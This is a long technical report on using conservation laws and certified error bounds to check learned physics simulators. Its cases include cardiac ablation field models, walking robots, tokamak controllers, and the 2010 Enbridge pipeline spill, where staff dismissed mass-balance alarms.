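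The cause was the grid, which has cells as thin as 1 nanometre to resolve the sharp change in field at the electrode's corners. An error of 0.1 millivolts in the voltage across such a cell creates a false field of 1,000 V/cm, whereas the true field in the tile next to the electrode's edge is about 6 V/cm at 1 V. The thin cells extend across the whole domain, so small errors almost anywhere produced huge false currents. The reduced-basis networks avoided this because their patterns vary smoothly across the thin cells.

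| Version of the neural operator | Width of the proven range, inside the training range |
|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 to 3,500 times the impedance |
| Trained on the error in current instead of voltage | 110 to 220 times the impedance |
| Original, with output on a triangle mesh | 2.8–5.1% |
| Triangle mesh and trained on the error in current | 0.89–1.37% |
| The same with twice as much spatial detail in each direction | 0.57–0.84% |

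Switching to the triangle mesh, which has tiny cells only at the corners, made the largest difference, while four times as much training data made almost none. Outside the training range, the bounds still ran from 0.09 to 42 times the impedance. These useless bounds reflected a real error, because the operator's currents were wrong even though its voltages looked accurate. Lesion maps depend on the slope of the voltage, so pointwise voltage error is a poor measure of quality here.

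A reduced-basis network takes about a millisecond per prediction and the check takes about a second, while Dovelos's solver takes 9.5 seconds on the same grid. The neural operator saves much less time. It takes 0.27 seconds per prediction and 1.1 seconds per check, while a standard finite-element package solves the same problem in 0.7 seconds. If both results are checked, the operator saves 0.4 seconds out of 1.8, but its proven range is at least 200,000 times wider. Larger problems should benefit more, since checking time grows in proportion to the number of grid points and solving time grows faster. On the finest grid, the solver took 333 seconds and the check took 13.

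### When a residual can bound the error

Without an exactly conserved current, a program has to multiply the residual by a stability constant to bound the error. Dovelos tried this on the ablation problem. The constant was known and modest, but the method gave no upper limit on the impedance, even for the conventional solver's nearly exact solution. The current came from averaging $\sigma\nabla v$ between neighbouring cells, so it did not quite conserve charge. Nearly all the violation lay in two cells, each 1 nanometre wide, where the electrode meets the insulating shaft. That violation raised the bound to about 3,100, compared with a true field size of 0.10. A better current would lower the bound, and an exactly conserved one removes the residual term.

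Stability constants work best for steady diffusion. In a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at a fixed temperature, a residual acts like a false heat source. A uniform source of strength 1 raises the temperature in the middle by 1/8, so the temperature error is at most 1/8 of the largest residual, plus any error at the ends. The same constant applies to a square plate with sides of length 1.

To use such a constant safely, a program needs the largest residual anywhere, and an ordinary check at grid points can miss a violation between them. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* closes this gap by passing ranges instead of single numbers through each layer of the network, both for the predicted field and for its derivatives. The result is an upper limit on the residual over the whole domain. Each calculation takes between 29 seconds and 9 minutes on a graphics processor and requires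 access to the network's weights, whereas Dovelos's checker needs only the output. Multiplying by the stability constants gives these error bounds:

| Equation | Limit on the residual | Proven limit on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heat in a rod | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Steady heat in a plate | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Vibration close to resonance (Helmholtz) | 0.28 | 18 | 0.0007 |
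| Burgers equation over one unit of time | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.0024 |

The first three rows give the largest value at any point, and the last gives a root-mean-square value. For the rod, the proven bound is about five times the actual error, which could be good enough for a decision. For the vibration problem, it is over 25,000 times the actual error. Near resonance, a small push at the right frequency can cause a huge response, so the bound has to cover the case where the residual contains exactly that push. For Burgers, errors can grow by a factor of about 100 over the simulated time. For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the bound grows by a factor of at least 480 million in 0.8 units of time.

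The certified residual can still reveal that a simulation is failing. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* ran a network on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation for 25 steps. The residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 between the ninth and eleventh, while the predicted values still looked moderate in size.

### A counterexample from control theory

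Even when an equation has a stability constant for the largest residual, it may have none for the average. One example is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is central to optimal control. Its solution $V(x,t)$, the value function, is the lowest expected cost of running a system from state $x$ at time $t$ to the end. The controller picks its action from the slope of $V$, so an error in the value function becomes a wrong action. The equation is

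$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \frac{s^2}{2}\nabla^2 V + \min_m\big[\,r(x,m,t) + m\cdot\nabla V\,\big] = 0$$

where $s$ is the strength of random disturbances, $m$ is the control action and $r$ is the cost per unit of time.

In *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that for one equation of this type, a function can have the correct final costs and an arbitrarily small average residual, yet an arbitrarily large error. Their proof covers averages of the $p$-th power of the residual for any $p$ up to a quarter of the number of state variables. The usual mean square has $p = 2$, so the proof applies when there are eight or more state variables. A robot arm with four joints has eight, an angle and a speed for each joint.

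A higher power $p$ gives more weight to the largest residuals, and as $p$ goes to infinity only the largest one counts. Wang and colleagues also proved that for a broad class of these equations, a small residual does guarantee a small error if $p$ is large enough. The required $p$ grows in proportion to the number of state variables.

In their experiments, the effect was much milder than the worst case. On a control problem with 100 state variables, a network trained to minimise the mean-square residual had an average error of 3.5 percent, compared with 0.27 percent when they trained it on the points with the largest residuals. With slopes included, the error fell from 11.3 to 2.2 percent. The counterexample therefore shows that a mean-square residual cannot certify a value function, but it does not show that networks trained on it will be badly wrong. A runtime check should use the largest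 residual, though a search over 100 variables can miss the point where it occurs.

### Estimating the error by solving for it

A program can also solve the linearised equations for the error, as described for fusion plasma, and subtract it from the prediction. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* proves that the error left after this correction is at most

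$$\frac{\gamma L}{2}\,\|e\|^2$$

on average, where $e$ is the original error, $\gamma$ is a stability constant for the linearised equation and $L$ measures how quickly that equation changes with the state. If $\gamma L/2$ is 1, an error of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.01, but an error of 2 could grow to 4. A program cannot work out from the formula alone whether the correction will help, because it does not know the original error.

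For a linear equation, $L$ is zero and the estimate is exact. But solving for the error then takes as much work as solving the original problem, so doing this for heart ablation would make the network pointless. The estimate saves the most work on nonlinear problems that evolve over time. In a model of brain tumour growth, each error estimate took one linear solve, compared with about 250 nonlinear solves for a full simulation.

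*Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* solves these equations only during training. A second model learns to predict the error from the inputs, and its output corrects later predictions. On a reaction–diffusion problem, this cut the average error to about 1 percent with 512 full simulations and 512 error estimates. Without the correction, the same two types of network levelled off at errors of about 6.5 and 9.5 percent, even with 8,192 simulations. Unlike a certificate, the correction does not guarantee the accuracy of any single prediction.

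### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem behind the certificate applies only to linear, steady, diffusion-type problems, which excludes airflow, turbulent plasma and the power flow equations. For problems that evolve over time, a bound must also account for how quickly disturbances die out, as in the long simulations. Dovelos expects the method to extend to three dimensions and to tissue whose conductivity rises with the field, but has tested it only on problems that are symmetric around the electrode's axis.

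The guarantee also depends on the specification being correct. If someone enters a conductivity in the wrong units, the checker will certify a solution to the wrong problem. The solver, the checker and the program that supplies missing currents also share the code that identifies boundary grid points, so a mistake in that code would affect all three.

The bound can account for some uncertainty about the inputs. A certificate must match the boundary voltages and conserve charge exactly. Neither requirement depends on the conductivity, so a blend of two certificates is valid at any conductivity. Dovelos used 17 certificates to cover every ratio of blood to tissue conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75. At 1,000 V, the treated depth stayed between 3.50 and 3.75 mm across that range.

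The lethal threshold matters more. Varying it by 100 V/cm either way widened the range of depths to 3.25–4.25 mm. The true uncertainty is larger, because a study that Dovelos cites found that thresholds of 270 to 500 V/cm fit the measured depths of lesions, while 790 to 1,000 V/cm fit their widths. Checking the predicted field cannot show which threshold is right.

A certificate makes such disagreements easier to investigate. For a two-electrode catheter at 500 V, Dovelos proved a depth of 2.75 to 3.00 mm, while a published model predicted 2.28 mm. The proof rules out numerical error in Dovelos's calculation, and any constant conductivity ratio in the tested range, as the cause of the disagreement. The cause must therefore be another difference between the models, such as the catheter's orientation, or a numerical error in the published one. Measurements in living hearts averaged 2.25 mm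 with a standard deviation of 0.85 mm, so they cannot show which model is more accurate.

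## Walking robots and plasma controllers trained inside a learned simulator

The heart ablation check deals with one problem at a time, which a person chooses. When a learned simulator replaces the plant during training, its inputs instead come from the controller being trained, usually a neural network called a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the simulator predicts the result, and a program scores the result and adjusts the policy to raise the score. The robot later runs the policy without the simulator, so the effects of a simulator error can persist in the policy after training ends.

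A walking robot is also an open system. Its motors add energy, friction and impacts remove it, and the ground changes its momentum by pushing on its feet. A conservation check therefore has to account for all the energy and momentum that enter or leave.

### Momentum and energy with feet on the ground

For vertical motion, the momentum balance is Newton's second law for the whole robot:

$$m a = F - m g$$

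Here $m$ is the mass, $a$ is the upward acceleration of the centre of mass, $F$ is the total upward force on the feet, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s².

Suppose a simulator predicts that a 50 kg robot is standing still while its feet carry a total of 300 N. The robot weighs 490.5 N, and standing still means $a$ is zero, so the residual is 190.5 N. Dividing by the mass shows that a real robot with only 300 N under its feet would accelerate downward at 3.8 m/s², dropping 12 cm in a quarter of a second.

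The force has to be an average over the time step. If the robot lands at 1 m/s and stops within a 20-millisecond step, its feet must carry about 2,990 N on average, although the force may be zero at the start of the step. Some planning software, such as that in *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (2026), treats an impact as an instant jump in velocity, so a check must compare the jump with an impulse (force multiplied by time).

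The same law for rotation can be used to check whether the forces act in the right places, because the body must start to tip if one side of the robot carries too much load. Some errors still satisfy both the force and rotation balances. For example, when a robot stands on four feet at the corners of a rectangle, adding 10 N to each of two diagonally opposite feet and removing 10 N from each of the other two changes neither the total force nor the tipping moment.

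Engineers already compute these residuals for planned motions. *Dynamically-Consistent Trajectory Optimization for Legged Robots via Contact Point Decomposition* (2025) measures how far a plan violates the two momentum balances and the friction limit, which caps the horizontal force on a foot at a fixed fraction of the vertical force. In a plan from the baseline method, the change in momentum did not follow the peaks in the ground force.

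Energy gives a weaker test. Raising the centre of mass of a 50 kg robot by 10 cm takes 49 J. If the motors delivered only 30 J (torque times joint speed, summed over joints and time) and the robot did not slow down, the other 19 J has no source and the prediction is impossible. If they delivered 80 J, friction and impacts may have absorbed the extra 31 J, and few simulators output those losses. On rigid ground without springs, the check can therefore only reject predictions that gain too much energy. The robot that stands still on 300 N of ground force passes because its energy does not change.

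### Simulators that leave out the forces

A program cannot compute the vertical momentum balance directly if the simulator does not output contact forces. *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) describes two kinds of simulator for legged robots. One predicts the robot's motion and the probability that each foot touches the ground, and the other predicts contact forces.

*DynaMimic* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot in a learned simulator that mainly predicts forces. For each of 15 body parts that might touch the ground, the network predicts a force and a turning moment. The vertical force cannot be negative, and the horizontal force cannot exceed the friction limit. A program then uses the robot's equations of motion to compute how it moves. Without this step, the simulator's prediction error was 59 percent higher. Policies trained in the full version made a real robot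 get up from the floor, turn a cartwheel and vault over a box.

The momentum law holds here by construction, but the network predicts a correction force for effects that the equations leave out, such as joint friction. This force acts on the trunk as well as the joints, so it could make up for a missing foot force. With 300 N at the feet and an upward correction of 190.5 N on the trunk, the equations balance and the robot stands still. Joint friction cannot push a whole robot upwards, so the correction on the trunk should stay near zero, and a program could raise an alarm when it grows large. Training penalises large corrections, but Xing and colleagues did not test such an alarm.

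### What a conserved quantity can test

The energy of an isolated system should stay constant. Bukowski and colleagues tested an otherwise accurate network that did not conserve energy, even though a program adjusted every predicted state towards the starting energy. The adjustments were approximate and relied on a second network's estimate of the energy.

Bukowski and colleagues also trained a network to find the energy by searching for a quantity that stays constant along each path. For a pendulum and a mass on a spring, the quantity it found was almost unrelated to the true energy ($R^2$ below 0.001). Any function of the energy is also constant, so constancy alone does not identify the energy. A small amount of training on the known formula raised $R^2$ to at least 0.996. A check therefore needs a known physical law, because recorded data may not be enough to recover it.

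A simulator can also conserve the wrong energy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained networks on three bodies that attract one another by gravity, then ran them for 100 times the length of the training examples. One network learned a formula for the energy, and its time steps nearly conserved a quantity close to that formula. This network was the only one of five whose energy error stayed within bounds in all 192 test runs. But the true energy was off by 710 percent after 2,000 steps, so the prediction would have passed a check on the learned energy and failed a check on the true energy.

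They then reversed gravity so that the bodies repelled one another. The network received gravity's strength as an input, including the new negative sign, but its predictions stayed closer to the old attractive motion in every test. A version built so that force is proportional to gravity's strength followed the new law. A check that uses the old energy formula can miss predictions that wrongly follow the old law, just as a power flow check can miss errors when its map of the grid is outdated.

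Friction is the law most likely to change for a walking robot. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, studied a learned simulator of a two-legged walker and varied the ground friction from 0.1 to 1.7. In the conventional simulator, the policy's score fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, as the gait collapsed. They also measured how far each step departs from motion at constant velocity. As friction fell, this departure grew in the conventional simulator but showed no detectable change in the learned one. The learned simulator had seen only the first eighth of a second of each run, which may be too little to reveal a slippery floor.

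Comparing positions with velocities would not reveal the wrong friction either, because slipping and gripping motion both pass that check. Testing against the friction limit would reveal it. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the feet cannot speed up or slow down a robot by more than about 1 m/s² on average, whatever the policy does. A program could test predicted motion against this limit without foot-force data, but it would need to know the friction coefficient.

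Conservation laws are more useful for finding faults in conventional simulators, where the correct law is known and the numbers are nearly exact. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) writes the laws as polynomials that should be zero or constant. The polynomials cover the energy, the positions of a robot arm's links, and the rule that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1. The paper tests them on 15 faults planted in simulators of a swinging two-link arm and a reaching arm. Without noise, deviations from the expected values revealed all 15 faults and identified the broken law each time. With slight noise, they did so for 12.

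A standard statistical test given the same residuals identified the broken law in 14 of 15 cases, so most of the benefit comes from the list of laws. Seven of the faults were wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. The program identified the right constant in all seven by recovering the faulty law from the data, but it needed almost noise-free data.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 simulated environments and found no change in the physics. One environment, a two-link arm, had a high residual floor. At its default time step of 0.2 seconds, the energy computed by the conventional solver drifts by 0.36 percent, which hid errors of up to 30 percent in a mass or a length. At a step of 0.05 seconds, the same test located errors of 0.1 percent. The program found no usable polynomial laws for two simulated running robots, and the method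 does not cover locomotion with frequent ground contact.

### How training finds the simulator's errors

Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the score the simulator predicts. Some of these changes lead to states where the simulator overestimates the score, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

Suppose 1,000 gaits are equally good, and the simulator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator will still overrate the gait it scores highest by about 3.2 on average. This error grows as training explores more gaits.

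The errors a policy meets are therefore not a random sample, which undermines any threshold that assumes they are. The conformal guarantee requires new predictions to be exchangeable with the calibration predictions, but training favours predictions that are not. Subtracting the residual from the policy's score may not solve this, because training would then favour states where the residual is small and the error still raises the score. The hidden transfer between the two water tanks shows that such states can exist.

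### A simulated robot that almost never falls

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator predicts the robot's state 50 times per second, and each policy update uses 100 predicted steps, or two seconds. Its developers released their code, one trained network and one 200-second recording of simulated trotting on flat ground, in which the robot never falls.

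Singh trained new simulators on this recording, and they were accurate on parts of it that they had not seen. Singh then trained policies inside three of them and tested the policies in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. The results were the reverse of what the learned simulators predicted:

| Simulator used for training | Predicted score | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released network | 2.07 | 10% |
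| Rebuilt, first | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, second | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, third | 3.79 | 100% |

Each policy ran for 80 episodes. The developers' own policy fell in only one, so the MuJoCo model was not too hard to walk in.

Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 percent of cases. The recording they were trained on contained no falls. The failed policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did. For the policy trained in the released network, the ratio was 1.9.

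Training on more data improved the predictions but not the policies. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo and trained new simulators on them. The best one predicted more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the developers' policy, which walks in MuJoCo, fell in 39 percent of episodes in this simulator and in none in the released network. Singh then trained policies in two of the new simulators, and none could walk. Singh attributes part of this to design mistakes, including too little training.

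Singh also made 18 slightly different adaptations of the released network to MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted better than the original at 1 and 8 steps ahead, yet 13 no longer produced walking policies. Running the developers' policy inside each simulator and measuring how well it followed commands predicted success better, ranking the simulators with a correlation of about 0.8. This test requires a policy that already works. It may also measure only how far a simulator has moved from the original, since the other 18 were all adapted from it.

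Singh tested one robot with one gait, in simulation, and could train the policies only briefly on a 2017 laptop. But the gap between predicted and actual success was so large that the broad finding is hard to dismiss.

### Which balance could have raised an alarm

Singh tested one physical check as an alarm, a score based mainly on the mismatch between the predicted joint speeds and the change in predicted joint angles. Across 97 simulators, a version of this mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the error after 100 steps. As an alarm for individual steps, the score had an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Resetting the simulator to the true state whenever the alarm sounded left 10 percent more error than resetting it equally often on a fixed schedule. Forcing the joint angles to follow the speeds made the error 2.3 times larger, because the relation is only approximate at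 50 steps per second.

Singh did not test any momentum or energy balance, so the rest of this answer is analysis, not a finding.

Checking the vertical balance requires the foot forces, which the simulator does not predict. It predicts the torques at all 12 joints, however, and the three torques in a leg determine the force at its foot unless the leg is nearly straight. A program could therefore infer the foot forces from the torques and the predicted motion, then test whether they support the body. This requires an accurate mass for each part of the robot, and it fails once a knee or the trunk touches the ground. The check would also have a high noise floor, because an error of 0.02 m/s in a velocity over a 20-millisecond step looks like an acceleration of 1 m/s², or 57 N for this 57 kg robot.

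A program can check for tipping errors without force data, by computing the positions of the feet and centre of mass from the joint angles and body tilt. If a 50 kg robot stands still with its centre of mass 10 cm outside its feet, gravity exerts a turning moment of 49 N·m and the robot must start to fall. A simulator that shows it still standing violates the angular momentum balance. Of all the balances, this one is closest to the fault Singh found, in which a robot that should fall does not.

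Whether a conservation check would have raised an alarm depends on why the policies fell. If the predicted robot hung in impossible positions, the tipping test would catch it. But the predicted walk may have been possible for a slightly different robot or floor. A policy might push sideways with 0.8 times the load on its foot, which works on a rough floor but slips in the MuJoCo model, where the friction coefficient is 0.6. A policy might also rely on motors that respond faster than the real ones. In both cases, the predicted forces and motion can agree exactly, so every momentum and energy balance passes.

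A simpler rule might also help. In the Robotic World Model, a separate network determines whether the robot has fallen, and it is never trained on the simulator's own predictions. A program could instead declare a fall whenever the predicted body tilts too far, as Xing and colleagues' training program does with tilt and height. This would catch falls that the simulator predicts but the network misses, but it would not help if the predicted body stays upright.

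### Forecast accuracy and control in a tokamak

Plasma controllers show a similar gap between simulation and reality. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding et al., 2026) describes an earlier case on the EXL-50U tokamak in China. A learned policy kept the plasma within tolerance inside the learned simulator, but in the real machine the plasma drifted after the policy took over from a conventional controller.

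The main study trained four learned simulators, each on 5,000 runs of a conventional solver. The training data differed in whether the plasma's physical parameters varied and whether the target current changed during a run. The study then trained a policy inside each simulator and tested it, unchanged, in the conventional solver. In each test, the policy had to steer the current to a target while holding the plasma's shape for 400 one-millisecond steps. The six tests covered three target currents, each with normal and altered physics.

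| What varied in the training data | Forecast error | Tests completed | Step at which the others ended | Tests completed after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 150, 374 | 0 of 6 |
| Physical parameters | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 377 | 3 of 6 |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 273 | 1 of 6 |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 173 | 1 of 6 |

The least accurate simulator produced the worst policy. Among the other three, the more accurate the simulator, the earlier its policy failed, but each of those policies failed only once, so this ordering rests on three runs. With one policy per simulator, the results show that the simulator with the most accurate forecasts did not produce the best policy, but not that greater accuracy makes policies worse. Two of the simulators also received the physical parameters as an extra input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect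 of the data.

The last column covers policies trained with random disturbances to their actions. These policies completed 5 of 24 tests, compared with 19 of 24 for policies trained without them, even though engineers often add such disturbances to make a controller more robust.

Shi and colleagues did not check the simulators' outputs against any physical law, and few laws could be checked from those outputs. Each simulator predicts 19 numbers per step: 12 circuit currents, the plasma current, and six measures of position and shape. Without a map of the flux function, a program cannot compute the Grad–Shafranov residual. It could test whether the voltage applied to each coil equals the coil's resistive loss plus the voltage induced by changing currents. But some of that voltage comes from changing currents in the vessel's walls, which the simulators do not output, so the balance would be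 missing a term, as it is for the water plants with unmetered stages.

### Monitors that use no physical law

Other alarms detect unusual predictions or actions. The Robotic World Model uses disagreement among five networks, and training subtracts this disagreement from the policy's score. On the released version, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the disagreement and the error after 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small, with only 4.6 percent of outcomes within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate.

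Such a penalty can also backfire. In one simulator trained on 6 million steps, the disagreement was so large that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The policy then learned to end each episode immediately, and the average episode length fell from 228 steps to 1.

In Or's test on altered robot motions, disagreement among five networks reached an AUROC of 0.83, better than positions alone. A score that compared each motion with a learned model's prediction from the robot's commands reached 0.97. A useful check therefore probably has to include the commands, whether or not it uses a physical law.

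In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine two signals to predict when a robot is about to fail at a task. The first is how unfamiliar an observation is. They train one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on observations from successful runs, so the copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations. The second is the policy's uncertainty. They have the policy generate many possible action sequences for the same observation and calculate how widely these scatter, allowing for a few distinct good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

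The alarm sounds only if both signals stay high for a short period, because a policy can often cope with a new situation and can hesitate briefly without failing. Conformal prediction sets both thresholds from successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure. Across five simulated and real environments, it detected failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods. Its guarantee covers only false alarms, as in the plasma check.

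Singh's results most directly support distance from the training data as a warning signal, because the failed policies had moved far from that data. Singh measured the distance afterwards to diagnose the failures and did not test it as an alarm. An alarm during training would be easy to act on because no machine is in danger. The program can stop the episode and restart from a recorded state, or continue in a conventional simulator.

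The threshold is harder to choose. The policy from the released network was about twice as far from the data as the developers' policy, and it could walk but fell in 10 percent of episodes.

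## Oil pipelines: what operators did when a mass-balance alarm sounded

When an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, its mass-balance software raised an alarm within about five minutes, but the company took more than 17 hours to recognise the leak. The control system at the Texas City refinery computed no such balance. Engineers wrote the pipeline simulator entirely by hand rather than training it on data, but the case is still useful because pipeline companies rely on a conservation check in live control, and a public investigation recorded how people responded to its alarm.

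### Oil in, oil out and oil in the pipe

A pipeline obeys the same balance as a water tank:

leak = metered inflow − metered outflow − increase in the oil stored in the pipe

The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's pipelines, lists a simple comparison of "meter out" with "meter in" among the electronic methods for detecting leaks. This comparison ignores changes in the amount of oil stored in the pipe, which rises with pressure because the oil compresses and the steel stretches. Computational pipeline monitoring can account for these changes. Meters cannot measure them, so a hydraulic model calculates them from the pipe's dimensions and live readings.

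*Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the leak-detection system that the Canadian company Enbridge used on Line 6B, a 293-mile pipeline from Indiana to Ontario. The software compared meter readings with the flows its model expected, and raised alarms based on periods of 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours. The 5-minute alarm signalled the largest leaks.

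One period is not enough. Suppose a pipeline carries 300,000 barrels a day, its meters can disagree by 1 percent without a leak, and the model's estimate of the stored oil can be off by 50 barrels. The meter error grows with the amount of oil pumped but the storage error does not, so the storage error matters less over a longer period.

| Period | Oil pumped | Smallest leak that stands out | Oil lost in that period |
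|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,042 barrels | 5.8% of the flow | 60 barrels |
| 20 minutes | 4,167 barrels | 2.2% of the flow | 92 barrels |
| 2 hours | 25,000 barrels | 1.2% of the flow | 300 barrels |

The detection limit is at least 1 percent of flow over any period, so a leak of 3,000 barrels (126,000 gallons) a day could go undetected indefinitely. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US pipeline regulator, explains that both errors scale with the flow rate, so the busiest pipelines can have the largest undetected spills.

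### Why starting and stopping cause false alarms

When pumps start, oil enters the pipe faster than it leaves, and the difference stays in the pipe. If the model gets this change slightly wrong, the error looks like a leak.

Vapour is a bigger problem because the model assumes a pipe full of liquid. Where the pressure drops low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, a condition called column separation. This usually occurs at high points along the route. Oil pumped in afterwards fills the gap instead of flowing out. Enbridge's procedure was therefore to treat the software as unreliable whenever it showed vapour.

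A gap in the oil column and a rupture can produce the same imbalance at first. A gap eventually fills, and the pressure then rises, whereas a ruptured pipe keeps losing oil.

Stopping the pumps causes the opposite error, because with no flow to compare, a balance alarm clears by itself whether or not the pipe is leaking.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Line 6B split open at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last stage of a planned ten-hour shutdown. Pressure alarms appeared almost immediately in Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Alberta, and a 5-minute balance alarm followed by 6:03 p.m. The analyst who interpreted the balance software blamed column separation. The alarm cleared within minutes because the flow had stopped. Two operators later told NTSB investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure at the Marshall pump station, just upstream of the break. The pressure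 there stayed at zero until the restart.

The next shift started the pumps at 4:04 a.m., and the first balance alarm came at 4:12. A second analyst also attributed the alarm to column separation. Enbridge's rule was to shut the line down if operators could not restore the liquid column within ten minutes. The shift lead instead followed an unapproved draft procedure, which started the ten-minute limit only after the estimated time needed to fill the line, in this case about 20 minutes.

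Alarms continued until 4:57 a.m., and the pressure leaving Marshall never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. At about 5:00 the operator reported that the estimated time had run out. Oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The operator had already told a colleague there that the line had either drained or was leaking. They stopped the pumps at 5:03.

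If the pumping rate had been steady, about 300,000 gallons were missing. That would fill about 1.6 miles of empty pipe of this diameter, or 2 percent of the 75-mile span that Enbridge had closed off during the shutdown. The missing volume therefore did not rule out a gap in the oil, known as column separation, but other evidence counted against one. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and Enbridge had no record of column separation there. If a gap had caused the alarms, the pressure should have recovered within about 20 minutes. When it did not, the staff stopped pumping but still attributed the alarms to column separation.

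At 6:35 a.m. they consulted the on-call supervisor. The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor approved another attempt to restart the pumps. The pumps restarted at about 7:20, the alarms returned at 7:36, and the discharge pressure at Marshall never exceeded 4 pounds per square inch. The operator shut the line down at 7:52 and told Sarnia that it looked like a leak.

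The next shift asked a regional manager at 10:16 whether to send someone to walk the route. The manager saw no need because they thought someone would have noticed a rupture and phoned. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none and left without contacting Enbridge.

An Enbridge supervisor had just given permission for a third start when a gas utility worker phoned the control room at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. Staff closed the valves on either side of the break within about a minute.

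The pipeline released an estimated 843,444 gallons. Operators had pumped 683,436 gallons of that, or 81 percent, into the broken line during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB report. Enbridge's emergency plan had allowed eight minutes to recognise a leak and close the valves.

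### Why the wrong explanation survived

Column separation was usually the right explanation for a balance alarm, and the second analyst estimated that it caused three out of five. Analysts received 1.6 to 4.2 calls about these alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Ruptures were so rare that few of the staff involved had experienced one. They practised for leaks once a year on a simulator that did not reproduce balance alarms.

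The wording of the procedures made matters worse. The analysts' flowchart told them to report that the software showed column separation and was unreliable, and to leave the restart decision to the operator. The control room, however, sorted alarms into "valid" and "false", and a restart needed approval from a supervisor or regional management only after a valid alarm. As a result, when column separation kept the check from working, the control room treated the check as having found nothing wrong.

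The software's model of the pipeline was also out of date, much like the power grid program that had the wrong list of lines. Staff had closed valves at another pump station, Niles, for an inspection, but the software still used pressure readings from behind them. This produced extra signs of column separation during the first restart, until the analyst corrected the settings.

The NTSB concluded that the staff gave more weight to the analyst's flawed interpretation than to reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure. The analyst had no formal authority over the operators but became the team's leader in practice, and the on-call supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the analysis. Enbridge had trained the operators mostly individually. The NTSB also found that the staff treated the absence of phone calls from Marshall as evidence that the pipe was intact.

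Other rules should have stopped the restarts. One required operators to treat a difference of more than 10 percent between oil injected and oil received as a confirmed leak. During the first restart, more than 80 percent of the oil was missing. The company had adopted the ten-minute rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota that released 1.7 million gallons. In that accident too, control room staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. According to the Board, breaking the rule had become accepted in the control room by 2010.

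### How often these systems are first to find a leak

Shaw and colleagues examined incidents that US operators reported between 1 January 2010 and 7 July 2012. Among pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, computational monitoring identified the leak in 17 of the 86 releases (20 percent) where it was working at the time. The general control system, which shows operators pressures and flows, did so in 43 of 152 (28 percent).

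Another table in the study covers 197 releases along pipeline routes, away from the operators' own sites. The two kinds of system together were first to detect only 23 of these, while members of the public were first in 45 cases and local company staff in 38. The 23 does not fit with the 43 for the control system alone, so the higher percentages may include leaks that the systems helped to identify but did not find first.

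These shares include leaks too small for any mass balance to find, so they do not show how often the systems miss leaks within their range. The oil industry's trade associations, commenting on a draft as API/AOPL (2012), objected that Shaw and colleagues had not analysed each incident to see whether a detection system would have helped. That is a fair criticism of what the shares can show, but leaks below the detection limit can still release a lot of oil. In the earlier example, a leak just below the 1 percent limit would release 29,230 gallons, the study's average, in less than six hours.

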